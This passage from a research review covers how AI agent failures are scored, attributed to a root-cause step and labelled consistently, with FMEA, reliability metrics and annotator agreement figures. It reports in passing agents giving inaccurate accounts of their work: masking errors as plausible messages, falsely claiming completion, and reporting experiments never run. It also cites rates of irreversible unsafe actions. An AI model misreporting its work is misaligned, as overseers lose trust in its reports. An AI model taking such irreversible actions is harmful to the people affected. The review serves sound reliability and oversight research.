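Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the method behind Microsoft's taxonomy, adds numbers. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) describes four steps: set the scope, list how each part could fail, work out effects and causes, and rate each failure. The rating multiplies three scores from 1 to 10:

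risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

A high detection score means that the failure is hard to detect. In *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), the occurrence scale runs from below 0.01% to above 5%. The detection scale is based on the chance that the failure goes unnoticed, and runs from below 0.01% to above 20%.

The first failure to score is a call that the agent repeats unchanged after the call has failed or returned an answer. *Taxi* (2026) counted between 2.6 and 11.4 of these per 1,000 steps, depending on the model, in agents that look for security vulnerabilities. At those rates, a 30-step run would contain 0.08 to 0.34 repeated calls on average, so the occurrence score is 10. The second is an irreversible unsafe action. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in 2,518 runs, and 75% were irreversible. That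 is about 2 irreversible actions per 100 runs, for an occurrence score of roughly 9. A keyword scan missed 77% of the unsafe actions, so the detection score is 10.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated call, with a harness that compares calls | 2 | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| Repeated call, without that check | 2 | 10 | 10 | 200 |
| Irreversible unsafe action | 10 | 9 | 10 | 900 |
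| The same action, made much rarer | 10 | 2 | 10 | 200 |

The severity scores and the detection scores for repeated calls are illustrative judgements. The ranking in the first three rows is sensible, but a wasted call and a rare, irreversible deletion both have a product of 200. *Comparision of Traditional and Fuzzy Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2022) lists this among the method's known shortcomings and notes that the method also neglects relations between components. Those relations matter for agents. In Rahman's software engineering runs, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one.

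Developers often lack the data for these scores. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) notes that, unlike hardware parts, language-model agents have no data sheet listing failure probabilities, so it uses ranges instead of single values. Severity is often a guess too, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) labels its own ratings "illustrative". Detection is harder to score when the agent hides evidence of errors. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant whose model turned errors into fluent, plausible messages to the user. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) keeps the more practical part of FMEA, linking each failure mode to its causes, observable signals and controls.

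*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapts failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to sort monitoring alerts about an agent that checks audit documents. The full design replaces FMEA's detection score with an exposure score for how widely a failure spreads, but the experiment used only severity because a test system couldn't supply the other two scores. In 220 runs, the monitors raised 10,453 alerts, and the severity rules sent 243 of them to people.

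That is a large reduction, but 220 of the 243 came from one fault in the simulator, which had counted hidden system files as documents, and only 23 concerned variation in the agent's behaviour. The monitors also couldn't distinguish runs with deliberately inserted errors from runs without them, because the agent's known design defects produced the same alerts in both. The sorting saved work, but the results don't show whether the most important failures reached a person.

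### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrow measures instead of failure categories. They reviewed practice in aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control, and derived twelve metrics in four groups.

| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs |
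| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks constraints, and how severe the violations are |

To measure outcome consistency, Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, calculated the success rate *p*, and averaged (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. The score therefore measures consistency separately from ability.

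The safety score is 1 minus the product of a violation's probability and its average severity, so it uses two of FMEA's three factors. If 10% of tasks contain a violation with an average severity of 0.5, the score is 0.95. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA and on 26 *τ-bench* tasks that earlier researchers had checked for errors. Overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on *τ-bench* and almost none on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low. Most models handled tool faults well but were more sensitive to rewording. Newer models estimated their overall chance of success more accurately, but on GAIA their confidence was no better at separating successes from failures. The most common violation on *τ-bench* was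 a wrong charge or refund.

Each benchmark used only one harness, and a language model judged the safety violations, so other setups could give different profiles. Like a success rate, the metrics don't identify causes.

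## Labelling the symptom or the root cause

A scheme that gives each failed run one label needs a rule for choosing which event to label. In the shirt exchange, a label on step 2 describes a bad handover between agents, while a label on step 5 describes a price that the worker misread or miscopied. The table applies four rules to that run.

| Rule: label... | Used by | Step in the shirt exchange |
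|---|---|---|
| every failure | TRAIL, and the first stage of AgentRx's annotation | 2 and 5 to 10 |
| the first subtask that failed | *Aegis* | 5 |
| the earliest failure from which the run never recovered | AgentRx | 2 |
| the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed | Who&When | 8 |

Labelling every failure avoids choosing between symptom and root cause, but long runs dominate the counts. Barke and colleagues marked 295 failures in 44 Magentic-One runs and 52 in 39 *τ-bench* runs. One Magentic-One run had 22 failures, nearly all repeats of two mistakes. The browsing agent kept missing arrival times for the requested date, and the coordinating agent kept proposing to ask for them by email.

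The subtask rule in *Aegis* starts from tool calls, so it skips the planner's message at step 2. The last two rules need different evidence. An annotator can see in the trace whether a run recovered from a failure, but not whether a correction would have saved the run, because the corrected run never took place.

### AgentRx's nine categories

Barke and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, call the first unrecovered failure in a run the critical failure and assign it exactly one of nine categories. Their 170 failed runs include 42 from Flash, an agent system that diagnoses incidents in cloud services, and 45 from the MAST and Who&When collections. The figures are percentages of the runs in each column.

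| Category | What goes wrong | *τ-bench* | Flash | Magentic-One | MAST and Who&When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction or plan adherence failure | Has the right goal but departs from the required steps | 20.5 | 23.8 | 18.2 | 33.3 |
| Invention of new information | Adds, alters or leaves out information without grounds | 2.6 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 17.8 |
| Invalid invocation | Sends a malformed tool call | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |
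| Misinterpretation of tool output | Draws a wrong conclusion from a result | 20.5 | 33.3 | 34.1 | 33.3 |
| Intent–plan misalignment | Misunderstands the goal and plans for the wrong one | 15.4 | 0 | 9.1 | 6.7 |
| Under-specified user intent | Lacks information that it needs to proceed | 33.3 | 19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intent not supported | Has no tool for the request | 5.1 | 0 | 6.8 | 2.2 |
| Guardrails triggered | Meets a safety policy or an access restriction | 0 | 0 | 20.5 | 2.2 |
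| System failure | Can't reach a tool or service | 2.6 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 97.7%, which is one run short of 45.

Malformed calls are the critical failure in only one of the 170 runs. As in *Aegis*, this is partly because the rule ignores calls that the agent later fixes. The count of zero for *τ-bench* may be slightly too low, because one of the paper's own examples is a *τ-bench* run whose root cause is an invalid invocation.

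Under-specified intent is the largest category for *τ-bench*, and it often isn't the agent's fault. In one run, the task's instructions didn't specify which of the shop's several black lamps the customer wanted.

A checklist of yes-or-no questions separates similar categories. For example, an agent that ignores a correct plan has an adherence failure, while one that misunderstands the customer and bases its plan on that misunderstanding has a misalignment. Annotators using these definitions agreed closely, with a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.89 on 30 shared runs.

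### Checking a trace against constraints

AgentRx is another tool that looks for the critical step automatically. It first converts logs from different systems into one format. A language model then writes constraints, which are conditions that a correct run should satisfy. Some come from the tools' schemas and the written policy, if there is one, and apply to the whole run. Others depend on what has happened so far in the run.

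Each constraint has a guard, which determines when it applies, and an assertion, which must then hold. In one *τ-bench* run, the agent looked up a product and told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx generated a constraint requiring that number to match a count of the options in the tool's reply. Code checks constraints like this one. A language model checks those that need interpretation, such as whether the customer explicitly confirmed an exchange beforehand, and passes them if the evidence is unclear.

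The tool records each violation with its step number and evidence. A judging model reads this log along with the trace and the checklist, and picks the first step whose violation is enough to explain the failure. The judging model can overrule the log.

Barke and colleagues compared the tool, which uses GPT-5 as its judge, with GPT-5 reading the trace without the log or the checklist. The table gives the share of runs in which each version picked exactly the annotated step.

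| Source of runs | Median steps per run | Judge alone | With log and checklist | Best version for that source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *τ-bench* | 36 | 29.9% | 39.3% | 42.7% |
| Flash | 3 | 80.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Magentic-One | 33 | 32.6% | 35.6% | 36.4% |
| MAST and Who&When | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% | 61.5% |

The headline results use the best version for each source, which a developer with a new system wouldn't know in advance. The fixed version in the fourth column still helps on three of the four sources, and on Magentic-One it cuts the average distance to the annotated step from 22.5 steps to 12.4. But it misses the exact step in most of the *τ-bench* and Magentic-One runs. With OpenAI's o3 as the judge, the log and checklist didn't improve step accuracy on Magentic-One. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* describes an earlier version with 115 runs and a gain of 23.6 points,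 so its figures differ from these.

The judge can also label a symptom because it is prominent in the log. In one Magentic-One run, the coordinating agent planned on the false assumption that a PDF had been downloaded. A policy block much later, at step 51, was prominent in the log, and the judge chose the label "guardrails triggered".

### Who&When and the correction rule

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the correction rule formally. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τₜ be the same run with a correct action in place of the one at step *t*. The label goes to

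decisive step = min { *t* : *Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τₜ) = 0 }

Their dataset, Who&When, has 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems, each marked with the responsible agent, the decisive step and a written reason. An algorithm generated all the systems except Magentic-One, which people designed. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the annotation and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. They judged by reading the logs and didn't run any corrected version.

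Zhang and colleagues then asked language models that are now old to predict the labels. Their best methods named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. On the generated systems, whose logs have at most ten steps, GPT-4o found the right step in 12.5% of cases when it read the whole log at once, compared with 19.1% for random guessing.

Barke and colleagues reannotated some of the same runs and describe one they labelled differently. The Magentic-One agents had to read a PDF. Who&When marks step 3, where the browsing agent failed to get the documents. The coordinating agent later handed the job to a file-handling agent, which downloaded the file. At step 33 that agent tried to open the file at a path that didn't exist, and the run never recovered. Barke and colleagues therefore label step 33 as invention of new information.

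They treat the Who&When label as a misdiagnosis. But step 3 could be right under the correction rule, because the run might have succeeded without the file-handling agent if the browsing agent had read the documents. The two labels are answers to different questions. A developer could act on the step 3 label by improving access to documents, and on the other by having the harness pass on the exact file path.

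### The critical step of the shirt exchange

Under the unrecovered-failure rule, the label goes on step 2, where the planner leaves out the price condition, because no agent restores it later. The category is harder to choose. AgentRx's definition of invention covers leaving out relevant information, but the question on its checklist is whether the claim was absent from all the evidence, and the condition was in the customer's message.

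The correction rule gives a different answer if the rest of the run stays as it was:

- Correct step 2 alone, and the worker knows the condition. It still notes "same price" at step 5, so it makes the exchange.
- Correct step 5 alone, and the worker knows that the large costs 5 dollars more. Nobody has told it that this matters, so it makes the exchange.
- Correct the missing argument at step 6 or 7, and the wrong exchange goes through sooner.
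- Stop the call at step 8, and the order stays as it was.

The rule therefore picks step 8, where the worker broke none of its instructions. None of AgentRx's nine categories describes what the worker did there. Labelling step 8 is still useful because it suggests adding a check before any irreversible call, whereas labelling step 2 suggests forwarding the customer's exact words.

This result depends on what a correction may change. If a correction may replace the call at step 6 with a question about the price, the rule stops there instead. Zhang and colleagues also say that the actions after the corrected step are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If those actions include the note at step 5, correcting step 2 is enough and both rules give the same result. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) removes this ambiguity by re-simulating the later steps with the same agents, which may or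 may not repeat their mistakes.

Some schemes settle such cases with written preferences. Qi and colleagues tell their judging model to choose the earlier step when later steps only repeat or spread a mistake, and to prefer the first step at which the agent had enough information to act correctly. That favours step 2, because the planner had just read the condition.

### What newer attribution scores measure

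Judging models from 2026 still find the labelled step in fewer than a third of long runs. Rahman and colleagues tested six, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the best found the first mistake in 26.8% of software engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. This target differs from Who&When's, however. A first mistake is the earliest decision that was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained one, so a first mistake need not cause a failure.

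Scores are higher on planted errors, but *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) shows why they can mislead. On 311 household-task runs from Who&When Pro, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found between 56% and 59% of the errors. A simple classifier that scored the words of each step in isolation found all of them. Since it couldn't compare a step with earlier ones, the wording of the planted steps must have been enough to identify them. On 55 natural failures from another collection, a similar classifier found 20.0% and GPT-4.1 found 54.5%.

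Labels can also be predictable from their position alone. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step was correct in 67% to 96% of cases, depending on the benchmark. They traced this to how annotators place labels. In *τ-bench*-style tasks, most failures are omissions, in which the agent gives up while the goal is still within reach. No step made success impossible, so by convention annotators label the point where the agent gave up, usually near the end.

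They then replayed 596 failed runs to find the earliest database change that made the correct final state unreachable. Only 66 runs, or 11.1%, had such a step, and on those the last-step guess did little better than chance. In the shirt exchange, that step is step 8, the only change to the order.

### Re-running an agent from points in its trace

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a finished trace shows only the order of events, so researchers who blame a failure on an earlier event should restore the state at that point, change only that event and let the agent continue. They note that *Who Broke the System?* defines the decisive step through such a correction, but has its judge reason about the log instead of making the correction and continuing the run.

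Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did restart the agents, although they changed nothing in the history. They restored a failed run as it stood after step *t*, let the agent continue many times with its remaining step budget, and recorded how often it succeeded. This share estimates *V*(*t*), the chance of success from that point. The loss at a step is

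drop at *t* = *V*(*t* − 1) − *V*(*t*)

In a failed run, *V* starts at the agent's usual success rate on the task and ends at 0. The drops add up to that success rate, so each step can receive a share of the responsibility.

The researchers applied this to 47 runs in which an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B failed tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using about 331 continuations per run. In one run, a routine search command at step 6 led the agent to the wrong class in the plotting library Matplotlib, and its chance of success fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32. Someone reading the trace would have little reason to mark that step.

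Four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, labelled the first mistake in the same runs. For 107 of their 162 labels (66%), the chance of success didn't fall at the labelled step. Only 7 labels were within the interval that contained the largest drop, while 67 were before it and 88 after it. A human annotator labelled 23 of the 30 failed runs in a subset, with two labels within the interval and 18 after it. Shen and colleagues measured ten of the human's labelled steps directly and found no drop at five of them.

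Part of this disagreement comes from the question the models and the annotator were asked. They were following Rahman's rule, under which a mistake that doesn't lower the chance of success is a valid answer, so their labels are poor evidence of a cause. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually over many steps and no single step accounted for half of the loss, so any rule that requires picking one step is arbitrary for those runs.

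Simulations suggested that the full procedure finds the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time, and 16 continuations at a labelled step could miss a small drop. The method also works only for tasks that the agent sometimes solves, which left 21 of 150. The findings apply to one agent and its step budget, though a smaller agent based on Qwen3.5-9B gave similar results on the labels.

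In the shirt exchange, re-running would probably support choosing step 2. After the planner's incomplete message, almost every continuation would end in the exchange, whatever the worker noted about the price. If the planner had passed on the condition, the worker might have read the price correctly in most continuations. The correction rule picks step 8 only because it assumes the worker would repeat its mistake at step 5, and one trace can't show how often that would happen.

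*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) grades a diagnosis by re-running the agent. A model names a step in the failed run and one replacement action, and the original agent continues from there five times. The score is the success rate minus that of a control in which the agent's own action is replayed, which corrects for runs that would have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. On 62 failures in a simulated retail back office, Grok 4.7 scored highest of 13 models, with 51.3 points. The method accepts any step where one replacement action rescues the run, even if that step is not the earliest cause. Scoring against a single annotated step would reject some of these repairs.

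Replays also need checking. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a test environment in which tools fail at random. The restored copies diverged from the original run in 9 states when the failure rate was 5%, and in 20 states when it was 20%. Copies of the same state agreed with each other, so comparing them would not have revealed the fault. The saved states lacked the position of the random-number generator that decides which calls fail, and restoring that position removed every divergence. Canale and Soulis check that each replayed step reproduces its recorded result exactly. Shen and colleagues compare results after masking details such as timestamps, and discard runs that don't match.

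### Errors that surface late

The gap between cause and symptom is especially long when agents operate desktop applications, because a wrong value can sit in a file or a form until something uses it. *CUA-RECOVERY* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) labels both the root cause and the first step at which the error becomes explicit. It defines the root cause as the earliest action that the agent doesn't undo and without which the task was still solvable. This definition combines the recovery and correction rules.

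To find the root cause of each failure, the study built tasks with a known correct value at every stage and compared each failed run with those values. People then checked the labels in the test set. Across 619 failures by six agents, the median delay between the root cause and the first explicit sign of the error was 17 steps. The sign came at least three steps after the root cause in 78.1% of cases. Among runs where the error surfaced, 60.0% showed it only at the final step. In one run, Kimi-K3 had to repeat a user's usual salad order. It failed to open the order history at step 3, but the error became evident only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished.

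A scheme that labels the first visible sign would therefore attribute many of these failures to how the run ended. Labelled by root cause, 57.3% of them come from planning and perception and 23.5% from wrong endings. The researchers repaired unrelated earlier mistakes so that each test case had one root cause, which makes these runs tidier than those in which Shen and colleagues found gradual decline.

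### Errors that don't decide the outcome

Labelling only the decisive step leaves the other errors unlabelled. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) uses the term implicit failures for local errors that agents correct, work around or carry forward without any one of them deciding the outcome. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled 1,828 traces of multi-agent systems and found implicit failures in 54.3% of successful runs and 75.2% of failed ones. The most common types were failed tool use, at 24.5%, and actions unsuited to the situation, at 23.0%.

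The researchers also recorded what happened to each error. The agent that made the error corrected it in 20.3% of cases and worked around it in 14.3%. A coordinating agent intervened in 9.8%, and another agent repaired the error in 1.4%. Another 17.6% remained in the run unrepaired. The remaining 36.6% were trivial, such as duplicate work.

Replays suggest that some of these errors mattered. Huang and colleagues restored failed runs to the point of an implicit failure, replaced the faulty step with a correction and let the system continue. In four of seven combinations of system and benchmark, the correction rescued 23.0 to 46.2 percentage points more failed runs than replaying the original step did. The other three showed no clear gain.

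An error that looks incidental in the trace may therefore have been worth correcting. But Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the corrections, and three of the four large gains came on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. A strong model's correction could have moved a weaker agent closer to the answer as well as removing its error. Canale and Soulis guard against this by discarding explanatory text from the replacement action, so a diagnosing model can't pass advice to the agent.

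## How consistently annotators apply the labels

Two annotators can agree on which step to label but label it differently. At step 5 of the shirt exchange, one might call the false price note a misread tool reply and another an invented fact, and the trace is consistent with either label. If annotators often disagree like this, the share of failures in each category depends on who did the labelling.

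### Agreement corrected for chance

The simplest measure of consistency is raw agreement, the share of decisions on which two annotators give the same answer. This measure makes rare labels look reliable. If a failure mode occurs in one run out of a hundred, two annotators who always answer "no" will agree on every run.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance if each gave the same number of yes and no answers but distributed them at random:

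kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose that two annotators decide, for each of 100 runs, whether an agent withheld information. Both say yes to 8 runs and no to 86. They disagree on the other 6, with each saying yes to 3. Their observed agreement is 0.94. Each says yes 11 times and no 89 times, so chance agreement is 0.11² + 0.89², or 0.804. Kappa is 0.136 / 0.196, or about 0.69. If yes and no had been equally common, chance agreement would have been 0.5, and the same observed agreement would have given a kappa of 0.88.

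The lower figure reflects a real weakness. At least one annotator saw withheld information in 14 runs, but both saw it in only 8.

Fleiss's kappa measures agreement beyond chance among three or more annotators. For each run, it takes the share of annotator pairs that agree. With three annotators, that share is 1 if all agree, one third if only two agree, and 0 if all differ. The average over all runs is the observed agreement, and chance agreement depends on how often the group used each label. Some studies instead calculate Cohen's kappa for each pair of annotators and report the mean.

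Kappa can also be misleadingly low when nearly every case gets the same answer. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model judged the same 179 failures from a shopping benchmark twice and gave the same yes-or-no answer on 91.6% of them. Kappa was only 0.17 because the model answered yes more than 90% of the time in each pass. The paper therefore also reports an adjusted kappa that always sets chance agreement at one half, which gives 2 × 0.916 − 1, or 0.83. A reader who sees only one of these numbers could think the labels are nearly worthless or very good.

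### The published figures

The table below compares the annotator agreement that builders of the main schemes report, and includes two further studies. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures of agents that carry out whole research projects into 45 patterns. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses four categories derived from MAST to label failed runs of three multi-agent systems on web tasks. Figures are kappa unless marked as percentages.

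| Study | Sample | Procedure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues (MAST) | 15 traces, three experts | Three rounds of five traces, with discussion and revised definitions after each | 0.88 |
| The same, on two new systems | Three experts | Final definitions | 0.79 |
| Barke and colleagues (AgentRx) | 30 runs, three annotators | Shared guidelines; mean of three pairs | 0.89 |
| Fei and colleagues | 50 runs, three experts | Five rounds, with revised definitions | 0.85 in the last round |
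| Li and colleagues (GitHub) | 150 episodes | Second annotator, blind to earlier labels | 0.65 to 0.71 |
| The same (research papers) | 80 records | Second annotator, blind to earlier labels | 0.61 to 0.79 |
| Shi and colleagues (Harbor-Index) | About 200 runs, two sets of labels | Yes-or-no tests for 12 failure modes | 0.66 pooled |
| Zhao and colleagues (command-line agents) | 1,184 failed runs, two annotators | Both reviewed labels drafted by a model | 0.78 to 0.94 |
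| Luan and colleagues | 536 failed runs, three annotators | Practice on other runs, then independent labels | 0.62 for the main category (Fleiss) |
| *ATBench* | 50 unsafe runs, three annotators | Comparison with the dataset's corrected labels | 67.3% to 84.7%, raw |
| Deshpande and colleagues (TRAIL) | 63 traces, four annotators | Separate set of traces to test agreement | "High" |

### Why the figures are not comparable

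MAST has one of the highest agreement figures and Luan and colleagues one of the lowest, but the two figures measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that MAST's definitions are clearer.

The first four rows with a kappa above 0.78 come from people who helped write the definitions or worked closely with those who did. MAST's three annotators spent about ten hours resolving disagreements and revised the definitions until agreement was high. This is a sensible way to write clear definitions, but any procedure that continues until annotators agree will end with a high kappa. The result shows that three people learned to apply the list alike, and someone with only the written definitions may do worse. Kappa fell to 0.79 on systems that had not been part of the annotators' discussions. That check was small, because the published human labels cover only 21 traces, about six of them from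 the new systems.

Fei and colleagues apparently used the same 50 runs in all five rounds. If so, part of their 0.85 agreement score reflects what the experts remembered from discussing those runs. Barke and colleagues measured agreement before they settled the last disputed definitions, so that revision didn't raise their score of 0.89. But their 30 runs came from the three sources they had used to develop the categories, not from the 45 runs they later used to check whether the categories transferred.

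Li and colleagues, who classified failures from GitHub and research papers, come closest to testing whether a newcomer can apply the labels consistently. Their pilot gave a kappa of only 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of borderline cases and because annotators interpreted the finer types differently. They then rewrote and finalized the codebook. A second annotator with 14 years of experience in computer science trained on separate material, then labelled the sample without seeing the earlier labels or any model's suggestions. Kappa rose to 0.61 to 0.79, which is lower than MAST's figure but better evidence of what another team could expect.

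The agreement figures also depend on what annotators had to decide. Barke and colleagues asked for one of nine categories per run, while MAST's annotators made 14 yes-or-no decisions per trace. Luan and colleagues analysed the same annotations in several ways and found a kappa of 0.62 for the main category, 0.57 for the exact set of categories, and between 0.37 and 0.72 for the presence of each category on its own.

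Pooling several failure modes into one kappa can raise it further. Two annotators who never read the traces could each say yes to a random half of the runs for a common mode and no to every run for a rare one. They would agree on half of the decisions for the common mode and all of those for the rare one, or 75% overall. A quarter of their answers would be yes, so chance agreement would be 62.5% and the pooled kappa 0.33, even though they know only which failures are common. Shi and colleagues report a pooled kappa of 0.66, but six of their 12 failure modes had a kappa below 0.5, and they charted those six together as "others".

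Agreement scores are less certain when they come from fewer runs. Luan and colleagues' score of 0.62, based on 536 runs, has a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 0.69. With 30 runs and similar labels, the interval would be about four times as wide.

The kappa of 0.62 also conflicts with other figures. With raw agreement of 89.9%, it implies that one category made up about 85% of the three annotators' choices. But no category exceeds 38% of the final labels, and the final record fully matches at least one of the three annotators in 81% of the runs. These figures can't all be right. The kappas for the individual categories are consistent with the final labels, so they are safer to rely on.

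In the study of command-line agents by Zhao and colleagues, both annotators started from the same draft labels, written by a model. If both accepted the same mistaken label, that counts as agreement in the kappa. The researchers could have found out how often this happened by having both annotators label some runs without a draft.

*ATBench* reports raw agreement with a reference set of labels, not agreement among annotators. Because it has many categories, correcting for chance would make little difference. If the categories of each type were equally common, the 67.3% agreement on its 14 failure modes would correspond to a kappa of about 0.65, and the 84.7% agreement on both the source of the risk and the harm would correspond to about 0.83.

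### From whether a run failed to why

Annotators agree more readily on whether something went wrong than on why. The reviewers of *ATBench* rarely overturned a safe or unsafe verdict, but they corrected at least one of the finer labels in 26% of the unsafe runs. They changed 67 failure-mode labels, 64 risk-source labels and 34 harm labels. In a separate agreement test, the three annotators' individual scores ranged from 60% to 72% on failure modes and from 80% to 88% on harms. The harm is often stated in the trace, but several failure modes may describe the agent's behaviour equally well.

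Fan and colleagues found a sharper drop. They study *state drift*, in which the correct fact is in the model's input but the agent acts on an outdated or incomplete version of it. Their judging model works through an ordered list of questions:

- Was the correct fact in the input?
- Is the reference answer well defined?
- Does the agent's answer address the question at all?
- Is it correct but in the wrong format?
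- Did the agent make up an answer when it should have declined to give one?
- Did it use the current fact but reason badly from it?

Only a failure that none of these questions explains can count as drift. Two passes of the same model agreed on whether a failure was drift in 72.7% to 91.6% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The researchers then compared the passes' explanations of why the wrong fact had won. Here kappa was between 0.00 and 0.09, which is almost exactly what chance would produce. (For one of the benchmarks, the paper also reports a kappa of 0.67 on the drift question. This must be an error, because kappa can't exceed about 0.58 with the 77.8% raw agreement given beside it.)

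In one of their cases, over several conversations, a user mentions a 1-gallon fish tank once, a 5-gallon tank in passing, and a new 20-gallon tank at length. The user then asks how many tanks there are, including the one set up for a friend's child. The agent answers two instead of three, although the 1-gallon tank was in its input and the question mentioned it. Judging models from two developers both concluded that the agent missed this tank because the other two were more prominent. The researchers chose the case partly because the two models agreed.

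In most cases the trace shows the available fact and the wrong answer, but not why the model preferred one to the other. Fan and colleagues therefore stopped trying to infer the mechanism afterwards. They wrote scenarios with known traps, such as a total that the agent must recalculate after an input changes, and recorded whether the agent gave the answer each trap was designed to produce.

Luan and colleagues found that annotators of multi-agent failures can agree on where a failure occurred but disagree on how to describe it. All three annotators chose the same event in the trace as the failure in 73.9% of runs, and at least two did so in 95.9%. Their complete records, which also include the event type, the main category and any other categories that applied, matched in only 39.2%.

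The least reliable category was repeated or stalled progress, with a kappa of 0.374. It combines two MAST modes, step repetition and failing to recognise when to stop. Annotators have to decide when persistence becomes a fault. Under the written rule, the label applies only if the agent repeats itself after the trace has established that its plan can't succeed. A first failed attempt, one justified retry, or a retry with new arguments doesn't count. Annotators could still disagree about step 7 of the shirt exchange, where the worker repeats a failed call unchanged, because they would have to decide whether a single retry was justified.

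Annotators usually disagree more on finer labels, but the number of labels isn't the only factor. On the GitHub episodes, Li and colleagues' agreement with their second annotator was 0.71 for who was responsible (three options), 0.69 for the stage of work (five), 0.67 for the ability involved (six) and 0.65 for the type of failure (65). On the research papers, agreement was higher for the type (0.72) than for the stage (0.61). Papers often name a failure without describing the run in which it occurred, which probably makes the type easier to identify than the stage.

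Fei and colleagues agreed more easily on failures that leave concrete evidence, such as code that contradicts the agent's report, than on failures that require judging how well the agent reflected on its work. They treat their counts of these judgment-based failures as less certain.

### Models as annotators

People can't read thousands of long traces, so most large counts of failure modes come from a language model that applies the taxonomy. Researchers check the model's labels against human labels on a small sample. The table compares the model's agreement with human annotators to the annotators' agreement with each other.

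| Study | Model annotator | People with each other | Model with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | o1, given examples | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Fei and colleagues | Agent with access to all files | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Shi and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Li and colleagues, GitHub failure types | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Li and colleagues, failure types in papers | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

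In the first three rows, the model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other, by 0.10 to 0.15. The GitHub row is an exception, possibly because the human annotator's tools included candidate labels suggested by a model, whereas the second human worked without them. High human–model agreement may then partly reflect the model's influence on the person. Li and colleagues treat these figures only as supporting evidence.

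Examples made o1 much better at applying MAST's labels. With only the definitions, o1 reached a kappa of 0.58. It found 62% of the failure modes that the experts had marked, and 68% of its own labels were correct. After the group added examples from its human labels, kappa rose to 0.77, and o1 found 77% of the experts' failure modes, with 83% of its own labels correct. Its raw accuracy was much higher, at 94%, because most modes are absent from most traces.

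The labels that o1 wrongly added partly offset the ones it missed. Its 77% recall and 83% precision imply that it assigned roughly 8% fewer labels than the experts, so a count over the whole collection can be close to the truth even if many individual runs have a wrong or missing label. The labels are therefore more reliable for estimating how common a mode is than for diagnosing a particular run. Even the totals are unreliable for a mode that o1 systematically misses.

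Fei and colleagues found that access to evidence mattered most for agreement. When they gave Claude Opus 5 the transcript of each run and asked for labels in a single call, kappa was 0.53 across the 45 patterns. They then built a judging agent that could also open the code, logs, data and final report, and run code itself. It had to cite a file, line or number for each problem it reported. Its kappa was 0.75, and the share of the experts' labels that it found rose from 63.5% to 80.7%. An agent may report an experiment that its logs show it never ran, and a judge that sees only the transcript can easily miss this. When the researchers grouped the patterns into four root causes, kappa rose to 0.83.

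The validation may somewhat overstate how well the judge agrees with human experts. It used the 50 runs on which the experts had refined the taxonomy, and the judge's instructions include rules drawn from earlier rounds of annotation. Human experts and a language model also decided together whether the judge's findings matched the human ones.

TRAIL sets a harder task, because the annotating model must find every error in a trace and name both its category and its location. In 2025, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both right for 11% of the errors, scoring 18.3% on the GAIA traces and 5.0% on the SWE-bench ones. It found the right location for 54.6% of the GAIA errors. Length was one obstacle. The average SWE-bench trace had more than 600,000 tokens (the units in which models read text), and o1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't process the SWE-bench traces. Almost every model missed all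 the errors in which an agent mishandled its context, the material in its input.

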